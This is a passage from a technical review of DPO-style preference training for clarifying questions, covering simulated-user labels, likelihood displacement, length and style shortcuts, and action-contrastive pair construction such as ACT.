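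DPO then trains on the pairs as usual. The starting models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, which are small by current standards. Zhang and colleagues first taught them to ask questions by supervised fine-tuning on 8,000 examples written by GPT-4. Half of these concerned ambiguities that people had identified, and half came from requests to which Llama 2 gave varying answers. For Llama 2, training on the second half alone worked better than training on the first half alone, and using both worked best. Zhang and colleagues had about 64,600 further requests for DPO.

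For comparison, they trained a second version on pairs of the same questions ranked by Starling, an existing reward model built from 3.8 million single-turn preferences. They trained a third version on questions ranked by how probable the wanted answers became after the reply, instead of by exact matches.

The test used 1,960 AmbigQA requests, of which 788 were unambiguous and 1,172 were ambiguous. The ambiguous requests had 3.7 answers each on average. GPT-4 simulated the users so that no system could benefit from having adapted to the simulator used in training. The measure was F1, which combines the share of a system's answers that were right with the share of the wanted answers that it gave. A system that asked a clarifying question got credit for an answer only if it gave that answer to the user who wanted it.

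| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, fine-tuning only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, DPO with Starling's labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, DPO with likelihood labels | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, DPO with double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Double-turn labels beat those from the single-turn reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points, and since the pairs differed only in their labels, the gain can be attributed to the labelling. But both responses in every pair took the same action, asking a question. The result therefore shows that simulated outcomes help a model ask better questions, but it doesn't show whether they help it decide when to ask.

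Oddly, with all three models, double-turn labels improved on Starling's by more for unambiguous requests (6.7 to 7.3 points) than for ambiguous ones (2.5 to 5.0). Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. Another possible explanation is that the simulated user knows the answer and hints at it. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer word for word, but a reply can hint at it without quoting it. In one of their training examples, the user asks who wrote the song "Ob-La-Di, Ob-La-Da", and the model asks whether they mean the primary composer or the co-writer. The simulated user who wants Paul McCartney chooses the composer, and the one who wants John Lennon chooses the co-writer. Someone who didn't know who wrote the song would have little reason to choose the co-writer. If the simulated user gives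 hints, DPO will favour questions that prompt them, and such questions may be useless to real people.

Another weakness is that the score weights every recorded answer equally, however common that reading is. If 95% of people mean leases and 5% mean loans, a guess of leases still scores only 0.5. A clarifying question with an accuracy of 0.9 scores higher, even though the guess would succeed more often among real users. The method would need an estimate of how common each reading is, which these datasets don't provide.

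The figures in the table come from two models, one that asks a clarifying question and another that answers after the user replies. When Zhang and colleagues merged them into one, F1 fell to 28.7 for Llama 2, 34.6 for Llama 3 and 31.4 for Gemma. These scores are still better than those for answering directly, but Llama 2 loses most of its lead over the version trained on Starling's labels.

### Deciding whether to ask

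Zhang and colleagues also trained a system that could either ask or answer. They added the direct answer to the six candidate questions, so a pair could contain a question and an answer. After DPO, the Llama 2 version asked in 56% of cases, up from 12%, and its F1 rose from 21.3 to 24.3. The other two models went from asking in about 40% of cases to about 60%.

To test whether the system asked at the right times, the researchers compared it with other ways of deciding whether to ask. One was a separate planner, another copy of Llama 2 trained only to predict whether a request was ambiguous. Its prediction determined whether to ask or answer, and the clarify-or-answer model wrote the question or the answer. They also tried prompting a chat version of the model to reason about whether the request was ambiguous, and choosing at random with the same overall rate of asking.

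| What decides (Llama 2) | Answers directly | Answer F1 | Agreement with human labels of ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DPO model itself | 44% | 24.3 | 53.7% |
| Separate planner | 46% | 23.9 | 59.0% |
| Prompted reasoning | 35% | 15.6 | 49.2% |
| Random choice | 44% | 23.4 | 52.1% |

The planner recognised ambiguity better than the DPO model, but its answers were slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model trained on double-turn labels also learns not to ask when it could not make good use of the reply, while the planner asks about everything that looks ambiguous. With the other two base models, the DPO model's lead in F1 was larger, at about 3 points. The planner's lead in recognising ambiguity shrank to 2.4 points for Gemma and disappeared for Llama 3.

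The explanation is plausible, but neither method is impressive. Since 60% of the test requests are ambiguous, a system that always asked would agree with the human labels more often than the planner did. For all three base models, the DPO model's answers were at most one point better than those from random choice. Training seems to have mostly taught the model to ask more often, and little about when to ask.

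The version of Llama 2 that always asked had an F1 of 32.8, well above the selective system, and beat direct answers even on unambiguous requests, so F1 alone gave no reason to be selective. Only the method's tie-break counts against asking. A developer who cares about the user's time would have to give each extra turn an explicit penalty, so that a question is preferred only if it improves the outcome by more than the penalty.

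The candidates also did not include an answer that covers several readings, which Zhang and colleagues suggest adding in future work. For the table of receivables, the two-figure answer would satisfy both groups of users without a clarifying question.

### Looking further ahead

*CollabLLM* extends the idea to longer conversations and to tasks without a list of known answers. Wu and colleagues score a response by continuing the conversation from it several times, with GPT-4o-mini in the role of the user, and averaging the results. In the language of Knox and colleagues, this estimates Q, the value of making this choice and then continuing, though the model continues as it currently does and not as well as possible. The score of a finished conversation is

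R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success might be measured by whether the final code passes its tests. The middle term penalises length, so extra turns lower the score, unlike in the method of Zhang and colleagues. A language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The simulation stops after a fixed number of turns to save computation, and two turns worked well. For DPO, the higher-scoring response at each turn becomes the winner and the lower-scoring one becomes the loser.

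Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way for document editing, coding and mathematics. They compared it with the untrained model under a prompt that encouraged questions.

| | Prompted to ask | DPO on simulated outcomes, with fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target text (BLEU) | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: share passing tests | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: share correct | 12.5% | 16.5% |
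| Interactivity for documents, coding, mathematics | 62, 34, 46 | 92, 52, 60 |

The large rise in interactivity is expected, because training maximised a score that included it. The gains in task success are more modest. In a separate comparison on document editing, look-ahead scores gave better results than scores for the immediate response, even when both included the same terms for success, length and interactivity. That comparison is the closest thing in this work to a test of look-ahead itself. In the coding example with the unrequested changes, looking ahead also reversed the judge's preference for the guess.

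The model trained on coding also asked more often on a task outside its training data. On Abg-CoQA, a set of ambiguous and unambiguous questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, and on 28% of the unambiguous ones, up from 10%. As with Zhang and colleagues, much of the change was an overall increase in asking. Average accuracy over the two types rose from 53.3% to 62.6%, but macro F1 rose by less than two points and stayed below GPT-4o's.

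*TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2026) uses simulated conversations to teach a model to find out a user's tastes. Each simulated user has a written persona, which GPT-4 can see when it writes an ideal response to the user's request. The model in training can't see the persona, so it has to ask questions. From ten conversations, Dou and Liu keep the one that makes the ideal response most probable and the one that makes it least probable. They fine-tune the model on the first and then apply DPO to the pair, with one loss for the questions and another for the final response.

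GPT-4 preferred the final responses of the trained Mistral 7B to those of the original in 83% of comparisons. Fine-tuning on good conversations alone reached 74%, and DPO without fine-tuning reached only 61%. Dou and Liu attribute the weak result for plain DPO to noise in the simulated conversations. GPT-4's judgments were also noisy, since the 83% is an average of 90% with one order of presentation and 76% with the other. After two rounds of training, the questions kept improving, but the final responses did not reliably improve. As in the main experiment of Zhang and colleagues, both sides of each pair ask questions, so training does not teach the model whether to ask.

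*Preference Tree Optimization* (Baruch, Butman and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how much looking ahead helps. Its model plays a counsellor who encourages people to give up smoking or lose weight. At each turn the model proposes several responses. GPT-3.5 plays the patient for a few more steps after each one, then scores each branch with a questionnaire. The best and worst responses form a pair for DPO, unless their scores are nearly equal. The conversation then continues from the best response.

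Baruch and colleagues ran seven rounds of training with no look-ahead and seven with five steps of look-ahead. On a scale where the untrained Llama 2 7B scored 3.45, the best model without look-ahead reached 3.78 and the best with look-ahead 3.98. The difference between these two models was not statistically significant overall (p = 0.08), but it was significant for one of the two questionnaires, on the relationship between patient and counsellor. Most of the improvement over the original model therefore came without simulating the future. Counselling is a different kind of task from clarifying a request, and it may be possible to judge a counsellor's response immediately, which isn't possible with a clarifying question. Even so, the result shows that a method with look-ahead can succeed for reasons other than the look-ahead.

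All of these methods label single responses, or at least questions and answers, by their simulated consequences. Action-based contrastive self-training, by Chen, Sun and colleagues, does the same.

### When users don't cooperate

In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a user always answers a question that fits their request. Real people may ignore it, misread it or leave. If a share c of users reply usefully and the rest give up, the good question succeeds for 0.9 × c of all users, which beats the guess only if c is above two thirds. With a simulator that always replies, c is 1, so the question wins the comparison even if half of all real users would leave. If users stay but don't reply usefully, the harm is smaller, because the model can still guess and has lost only a turn.

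*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) builds simulators that are less helpful in four ways, one of which is writing incomplete messages such as "Book train, 2". A user who answers "Do you mean lease receivables or loan receivables?" with "yes" also leaves the request ambiguous.

There is good evidence that ordinary simulators are too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 customer service tasks carried out with an AI agent. The simulators were more cooperative than people, gave more of the relevant information at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. Agents therefore succeeded more often with simulators than with people. On an index of resemblance to human users, people scored 92.7 against one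 another, the best simulator scored 76.0, and GPT-4o-mini, the simulated user in *CollabLLM*, scored 72.1. Simulators also gave more favourable ratings than people did, which is a concern for any method that bases its labels on a language model's judgement of the conversation.

The errors vary across users and tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) reports a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. They were the least accurate substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English.

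These studies are about evaluation. A simulator's value for training depends on whether an assistant that learns from simulated users does better with real ones. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using reinforcement learning to train copies of one assistant, changing only the simulator. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with a role-playing language model won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The one trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58%.

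The assistant's scores with the role-playing simulator rose during training, but the improvement didn't carry over to people. Giving the role-player personas, such as an impatient user, helped on an automated benchmark, though less than real messages did. A larger role-playing model made little difference. The gap was widest for creative writing, role play and editing. Mathematics and coding showed no significant difference, perhaps because these tasks have right answers that depend less on how the user behaves. If so, the results of Zhang and colleagues on factual questions may be less vulnerable than those on open-ended tasks, though the problem of hints remains.

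In Wu and colleagues' user study, by contrast, 201 people wrote documents with the help of an assistant, and those who worked with *CollabLLM* were 17.6% more satisfied than those with the original model and took 10.4% less time. Its simulator was also a role-playing model, so role-play can evidently produce an assistant that people like, at least for a task close to the training data. But the participants were paid and had to continue for at least eight turns, so they couldn't respond to a clarifying question by leaving. Some complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given.

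*SimulatorArena* (2025) argues that simulated users are an effective and cheap substitute for people in evaluation, but it is hard to know when a given simulator is good enough. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that four existing sets of tests all failed to detect when a simulated user gave one agent more favourable feedback than the others, even though this changed the agents' scores and ranking. A simulated user that favoured agents that ask questions would have the same kind of bias.

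How closely a simulated user resembles real people may not be the right test of its usefulness for training. Suh and colleagues built their successful simulator by following the recipe of an earlier one, UserLM, which scored only 62.0 for resemblance in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, below most of the role-playing models. However, UserLM learned from open conversation, while Zhou and colleagues tested it as a customer with detailed instructions. A developer who wants to label clarifying questions by simulated replies would do better to check how real users respond to the trained model than to rely on either score.

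## How training moves probability between actions

Correct labels don't determine what a model learns from them. Suppose an annotator prefers a good question to a guess because asking is the right action. The update makes that question more likely relative to that guess, but this may or may not make the model ask more often.

### Splitting the margin into action and wording

A short derivation, made here for the purpose, shows what the loss can and cannot see. Each response takes one action, so write P(a | x) for the total probability of all the responses to prompt x that take action a. The probability of a response is then the probability of its action times the probability of its exact wording given that action:

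π(y | x) = P(a | x) × P(y | a, x)

Taking logarithms splits the implicit reward into βA(a) + βW(y), where

A(a) = log[ P_θ(a | x) / P_ref(a | x) ]

W(y) = log[ P_θ(y | a, x) / P_ref(y | a, x) ]

The margin between winner and loser becomes

m = β[ A(a_w) − A(a_l) ] + β[ W(y_w) − W(y_l) ]

When both responses in a pair take the same action, the first bracket is zero. The loss then depends only on wording and does not directly constrain how often the model takes that action.

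In a different-action pair, both brackets remain, but the loss depends only on their sum. Suppose the reference model asks a question 20% of the time, the good question makes up 5% of its questions, and the guess makes up 50% of its answers. With β at 0.1, the three trained models below all have a margin of 0.2 and a loss of 0.598.

| | How often it asks | Good question's share of questions | Guess's share of answers | Action bracket | Wording bracket |
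|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 5% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Asks more | 65% | 5% | 50% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Asks as often | 20% | 20% | 27% | 0 | 2.0 |
| Asks less | 10% | 50% | 30% | −0.8 | 2.8 |

The annotator meant that the model should ask more often, so a model that asks less often after training has learned only to favour a particular question.

Across many pairs, the wording of the questions varies while the choice to ask stays the same, so the action probably accounts for much of the margin. Consistent with this, Zhang, Knox and Choi's clarify-or-answer model asked far more often after DPO. There is less reason to expect the action to account for much of the margin when the dataset is small and every question has the same form.

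Same-action pairs can also change how often a model takes an action, even though the loss doesn't depend on it. In a simple model, each response has its own adjustable score, and probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. A DPO update raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount. For example, a good question might start at 5%, a poor question at 15% and a guess at 80%, with training only on the two questions, so no label favours or opposes asking. The model's total probability of asking starts at 20%, falls to 17.8% when each score has moved by 0.55, returns to 20% at 1.1 and reaches 33% at 2. Asking becomes rarer while the losing question is more likely than the winning one, and more common after that.

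### Likelihood displacement

In a real model the responses share parameters, and the side effects can be much larger. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report likelihood displacement, in which winners and losers both become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the displacement benign when the lost probability goes to responses about as good as the winner, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones.

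Razin and colleagues' simplest experiments use single-token responses. Each prompt contains a statement, and the model says whether it agrees. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The probabilities below are averages at the point of the largest fall.

| Model | Winner over loser | Winner's probability | Tokens that gained include |
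|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

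The preferred token lost probability in every case. When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the lost probability went to near-copies of the preferred token, differing in capitalisation or a leading space. When they had similar meanings, much of it went to tokens that meant the opposite.

A model stores a vector W(z), called an unembedding, for each token z, and the token's score is the inner product of W(z) with the model's internal state. Training on winner y⁺ and loser y⁻ pushes the state in the direction W(y⁺) − W(y⁻), so the score of any other token z changes in proportion to the inner product of W(z) with that difference. If W(y⁺) and W(y⁻) are nearly the same, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the winner's meaning.

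A made-up example in two dimensions shows the effect. The first coordinate stands for disagreement and the second for emphasis, with "No" at (3, 0), "Never" at (3, 2) and "Yes" at (−3, −1). If "No" is preferred to "Never", subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, −2), so the disagreement coordinates cancel. The scores then change in proportion to 0 for "No", −4 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". The probability of "Yes" therefore rises relative to that of "No", and the probability of "No" itself falls if "Never" was initially less than half as likely as "Yes".

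For longer responses, similarity also depends on the internal states, or hidden embeddings, that the model passes through as it reads each response. Razin and colleagues derived a measure of this, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = ⟨ H⁺, H⁻ ⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

Here H⁺ is the sum of the hidden embeddings over the winner's tokens and H⁻ the sum over the loser's. A higher score means the two responses are more similar, and the theory predicts that such pairs cause more displacement. To test this, three models were trained on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from different points in the ranking by score. The order of the scores matched the order of displacement exactly. Training on the highest-scoring pairs sharply lowered the winners' log-probabilities, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised them. Edit distance, a more obvious measure of similarity, did not predict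 displacement.

### A model that learned to refuse less

Razin and colleagues then tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every request in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe prompts, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it was used as the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model chose between the two.

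After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The labels did not favour complying over refusing, and helpfulness was not a training criterion.

The dataset was meant to teach refusal, but in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so most of the comparisons were between ways of phrasing a refusal. If responses are divided into refusing and complying, these are same-action pairs, and the action bracket in their margin is zero. Most of the remaining pairs must have been same-action pairs too, at least for Llama. If 74.4% of its sampled responses were refusals, and more than 70% of pairs contained two refusals, then fewer than 9% of pairs could have contained one refusal and one compliant response.

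Training only on pairs with two refusals reduced refusals, and so did training only on pairs with two non-refusals. Pairs with one of each tended to have lower length-adjusted CHES scores. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, DPO made the models refuse more often than before. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more made refusals fall again. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss on the full dataset also prevented the fall, though it raised refusals less than filtering did.

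This is the best evidence that contrasting actions can protect against harmful displacement, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the contrast. The filter favours pairs in which a refusal beats a compliant response, and training on those pairs rewards refusing directly. Some of the recovery may come from this direct reward rather than from the lower similarity between responses. The single-token results also suggest that contrast changes where the probability goes more reliably than it stops the preferred response from losing probability.

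For clarifying questions, training the good question against the poor one could similarly make the model guess instead of asking. The systems that Zhang, Knox and Choi trained on pairs of questions always asked by design, so such a change could not be detected from their scores. Adding a fine-tuning term on the winner would probably prevent it, but raising the probability of that question would also make the model more likely to ask, even though the pair's label only concerned which question was better. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes using very similar pairs only as comparison signals, without training on them directly.

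### Shortcuts in different-action pairs

A question and an answer differ in many ways besides the action, and DPO can lower the loss through any of them. Length is the best-documented difference. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data, where preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. Across this dataset and a summarisation dataset, ordinary DPO produced responses about twice as long on average, well outside the range of the training data. A smaller β made them even longer.

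One correction for length penalises the underlying objective by α per token, which adds α(|y_w| − |y_l|) to the margin, where |y_w| and |y_l| are the numbers of tokens in the winner and loser. Pairs with a shorter winner then get larger updates, and pairs with a longer winner get smaller ones. At matched lengths, the correction improved win rates by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries.

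On different-action pairs, the correction could give too much weight to labels that favour asking, because clarifying questions tend to be short. With a question of 15 tokens, an answer of 200, and α at 0.01, the value that Park and colleagues used in one of their dialogue experiments, the initial gradient weight is 0.86 if the question is preferred and 0.14 if the answer is preferred, instead of 0.5 in both cases. A label in favour of asking therefore starts with about six times the weight of a label in favour of answering, only because the question is shorter.

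Automated judges can also add a bias towards longer or shorter responses. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model scored verbose responses higher, while several newer ones penalised them so much that short wrong answers scored higher than long correct ones. Such a penalty would benefit short guesses. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes part of the length bias to DPO's loss, and reports that a modified loss shortened outputs by 10% to 40%.

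Style becomes a shortcut when winners and losers come from different writers. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied datasets in which a larger model writes every winner and a smaller one every loser, as in the Olmo 3 recipe. If a stylistic feature appears in a share p_w of the winners and p_l of the losers, they prove that someone who looked only at that feature would identify the winner with accuracy

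½ + ½ |p_w − p_l|

If an opening phrase appears in 70% of winners and 20% of losers, it predicts the winner with 75% accuracy, and collecting more pairs doesn't reduce that accuracy. When Curci and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B on responses from many models ranked by a judge, its average score over four benchmarks rose by 4.80 points. With the same prompts and a single pair of generators, the score fell by 0.14 points on average. Using more generators without a judge recovered part of the difference for most of the models they tested.

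Having one model write all the clarifying questions and another write all the guesses creates the same problem. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) address it by adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in surface features, and labelling each response as preferred half the time. This even split pulls the model back towards the reference model's ratio, so training on ties weakens any learned preference for the surface feature. They found that ties help most when they have a large margin under the trained model, in either direction. For clarifying questions, one could pair two equally good questions in different styles, which would make it harder for the model to satisfy a different-action pair by favouring one wording.

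The opening words matter especially because they usually determine the action. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on a preference dataset after cutting every response to its opening part. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with a length-controlled win rate of 21.45% on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges responses to instructions. Training on full responses raised it to 24.90%, on the first half to 25.19%, and on the first 40% to 24.85%. With only the first quarter, the gain disappeared. They also found that a DPO-trained model differed from its reference model mostly in the early tokens.

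This concentration on early tokens may help teach a model when to ask, but it is less helpful for teaching it what to ask. The opening words "Do you mean" are enough to distinguish the good question from the guess, but the words that make the question good come later. Once the opening words have produced a margin of 3, the gradient weight is below 0.05 and the later words receive almost no training. This is one argument for using two training phases, one for choosing the action and one for carrying it out.

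Training can also reduce the loss without changing behaviour when the losing response is one the model would never write. Suppose training lowers the probability of such a response from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻⁴⁰. With β at 0.1, that adds 2.3 to the margin and reduces the loss from 0.693 to 0.096, but users would never notice the difference. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that gaps among the winning responses matter too. If every winning question is vague, DPO does not directly train the model to make the good question more likely.

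### Minimal revisions and anchored losses

One way to remove shortcuts is to make the two responses nearly identical except for what matters. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). The model in training writes the rejected response, and a stronger model revises it as little as possible to produce the preferred one.

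They compared four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each with several losses. GPT-4 Turbo served as reviser and judge. One alternative loss was APO-zero, from a family they call Anchored Preference Optimization:

L = −σ( r(y_w) ) + σ( r(y_l) )

where r is the implicit reward. Unlike DPO, which constrains only the difference between the two rewards, APO-zero gives each its own term, which pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down. A variant called APO-down lowers both, and the loser more, for datasets whose winners are worse than what the model already writes.

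The figures below are the largest gains, in percentage points, across 18 checkpoints on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers.

| Dataset | DPO, June version | DPO, August version | APO-zero, June | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged pairs from other models | 1.10 | 4.30 | 0.80 | 4.65 |
| Judged pairs from the model itself | 4.00 | 5.20 | 4.65 | 5.35 |
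| CLAIR revisions | 0.55 | 5.05 | 7.65 | 5.95 |
| Stronger model's responses as winners, without revision | −5.00 | −3.10 | −1.70 | −4.85 |

The last two datasets both pair the model's own response with a winner from a stronger model, but the uncontrolled pairs made the model worse and the revisions made it better. This supports the case against letting pairs differ in many ways at once, and it agrees with Curci and colleagues' results. The size of the benefit is less certain, because with APO-zero, CLAIR leads judged pairs from the model itself by 3 points on the June version and 0.6 on the August one.

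Razin and colleagues recommend clearly distinct responses, and their theory may explain why plain DPO did so poorly with CLAIR in June. CLAIR's minimal revisions closely resemble the originals, so they are likely to cause displacement. APO-zero counteracts this by rewarding a higher probability for the winner. Similar responses may still give a cleaner signal, as long as the loss keeps the winner's probability from falling.

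Even a light revision can change the action a response takes. In one example from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, the original answer ends by asking how the user would rate the relevance of something, and the revision drops the question.

Models trained on pairs they wrote themselves (on-policy) did better than models trained on pairs from other models (off-policy). On-policy pairs also avoid rejected responses that the model would never produce. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy sampling, because about 80% of the preferred responses in the off-policy pairs came from models weaker than the one being trained. Chen, Sun and colleagues tested this effect more directly for questions and answers by removing on-policy sampling from their method.

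### Pairs that are too easy or too close

When one response asks a question and the other gives an answer, a model can tell them apart by their first few words, so such pairs may be too easy to teach it much. The evidence is mixed. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two responses' ratings and trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each. Pairs with large gaps gave the best results and pairs with small gaps the worst. They propose using DPO on the easier pairs, then supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses from the small-gap pairs. This combination beat ordinary DPO on three benchmarks.

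By another measure, easy pairs can harm training. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated how strongly each pair's gradient pushed a model in the direction that lowers validation loss. Pairs whose estimates fell in the middle third helped most. Pairs in the top third tended to have large implicit-reward margins already, and they led the model to fit a minority of pairs at the expense of the others. Whether a pair helped or harmed could also depend on the model.

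"Easy" means different things in the two results. Pang and colleagues measured how a judge rated the responses, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured the effect on a particular model. A question and an answer could have nearly equal ratings and still be very easy for the model to tell apart, so a filter based on ratings alone might miss the problem.

### Reweighting tokens and holding probability in place

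Two recent methods change the loss instead of the pairs. In *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) use "ambiguous" to mean content that appears in both responses, in the same or similar words, not unclear requests. DPO raises the probability of a shared token in the winner and lowers it in the loser, and they argue that these conflicting updates hinder training. Their method compares each token with the tokens of the other response. A token with a close match and similarity S gets the reduced weight (1 − S)², distinctive tokens get extra weight, and a small added network learns the similarity cutoffs.

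On Arena-Hard, this gave a Llama 3.1 8B base model a win rate of 41.0%, compared with 26.0% for DPO, and the instruction-tuned version 42.7%, compared with 29.6%. Random weights gave no improvement. But the method also includes a term that rewards a higher probability for the winner, which may account for some of the gain. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the theory needs more work. The cancellation they describe is also not obviously harmful, because if two updates to a shared word cancel exactly, training has no net effect on that word, which is often desirable.

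In a different-action pair, the weights could favour which action to take over how well it is carried out. The good question and the two-figure answer both mention lease and loan receivables, so the method would give those words less weight and give more to "Do you mean" and the figures. This helps the model learn when to ask, but the question is good because it names the two rows.

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, address displacement more directly. In their example, a model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and trains on a preference for B over A. DPO may lower both A and B, so that C, which nobody compared with anything, becomes more likely. Their method adds a penalty that is lowest when the pair's total stays where it was:

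λ ( log[ ( π̄_θ(y_w) + π̄_θ(y_l) ) / ( π̄_ref(y_w) + π̄_ref(y_l) ) ] )²

The bar means that each response's probability is raised to the power 1/|y|, which gives the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Without this, response length would dominate the sum. Im and colleagues also found that a few tokens cause much of the displacement. In DPO-trained Llama 3.1 8B, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the log-probability of the worst-affected token in a response typically fell by about 10. The penalty acts mainly on tokens with such large drops.

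| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | Average change on seven general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | – |
| DPO | 21.7% | −3.25 |
| DPO with the penalty and length normalisation | 25.0% | +3.04 |
| DPO with a fine-tuning term | 4.1% | +0.53 |

The method also improved DPO on both measures for Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B. Results were mixed when Im and colleagues added the penalty to SimPO, a related loss that doesn't use a reference model. For OLMo 7B, the penalty improved the responses, but the average change on general benchmarks worsened from −0.73 to −4.81.

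For a different-action pair, the penalty does not ensure that probability moves from the guess to the question rather than to some third response, because it uses typical probabilities per token instead of the probabilities of whole responses. Suppose the good question has ten tokens and a log-probability of −20, and the guess has four tokens and a log-probability of −12. Their typical probabilities per token are then 0.135 and 0.050. If training raises the question to −18, the penalty is zero when the guess falls to about −15.7. The pair's combined probability has then dropped by 97%, and nearly all the probability the guess lost has gone to responses outside the pair. Those responses could be other clarifying questions or other guesses, and the penalty is the same either way.

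## Building pairs that contrast actions

These corrections change the loss or how similar the two responses are. In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen and colleagues keep the DPO loss unchanged and change the pairs instead. Their method, action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), starts from pairs in which one response asks a clarifying question and the other answers, then keeps replacing one of the two responses as the model learns.

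### Writing a loser that takes the other action

ACT needs recorded conversations in which an assistant sometimes asked and sometimes answered. Before training, it turns each assistant turn into a pair:

1. The dataset's annotation gives the action the assistant took.
2. The recorded turn becomes the winner.
3. Another language model, Gemini Ultra 1.0, writes a loser that takes the other action.

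Suppose the recorded assistant responded to the question about receivables with "What kind of recorded investment are you asking about?" Gemini then writes an answer, which becomes the rejected response in the pair, and the assistant's clarifying question becomes the preferred one. If the recorded assistant had answered, Gemini would write a clarifying question instead. Gemini's prompt contains ten example conversations, with a line before each assistant turn labelling it as a question or an answer.

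Each of these pairs contrasts asking a question with answering, but which action wins depends on the request. A general shift towards asking increases the margin when the question won and reduces it when the answer won. To lower the loss on both kinds of pair through its choice of action, the model has to ask more when a request is ambiguous and less when it is clear.

ACT treats the action the assistant took in the recorded conversation as the right one, whereas Zhang, Knox and Choi's double-turn preferences use simulated outcomes to decide which action is right. ACT therefore works only if the recorded assistant asked clarifying questions at the right moments.

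At this stage all the winners come from the dataset and all the losers come from Gemini, so style could reveal the winner, as in the datasets that Curci and colleagues studied. The ten examples probably bring Gemini's style closer to the dataset's, but style may still reveal the winner.

### Replacing a response during training

Gemini's losers may also be responses that the model in training would never write. To avoid wasting updates on them, ACT samples from the model itself. For each pair in a training batch, it does the following:

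1. The model in training writes its own response to the prompt.
2. A classifier, Gemini Ultra with ten examples, decides whether the response asks or answers.
3. If the action differs from the recorded one, the response replaces the loser.
4. If the action matches, the conversation continues. A simulated user replies to each question until the model gives an answer.
5. A test designed for the task compares that answer with the one on record. If it passes, the whole trajectory replaces the winner. If it fails, the trajectory replaces the loser.
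6. The model takes a DPO step on the resulting pair.

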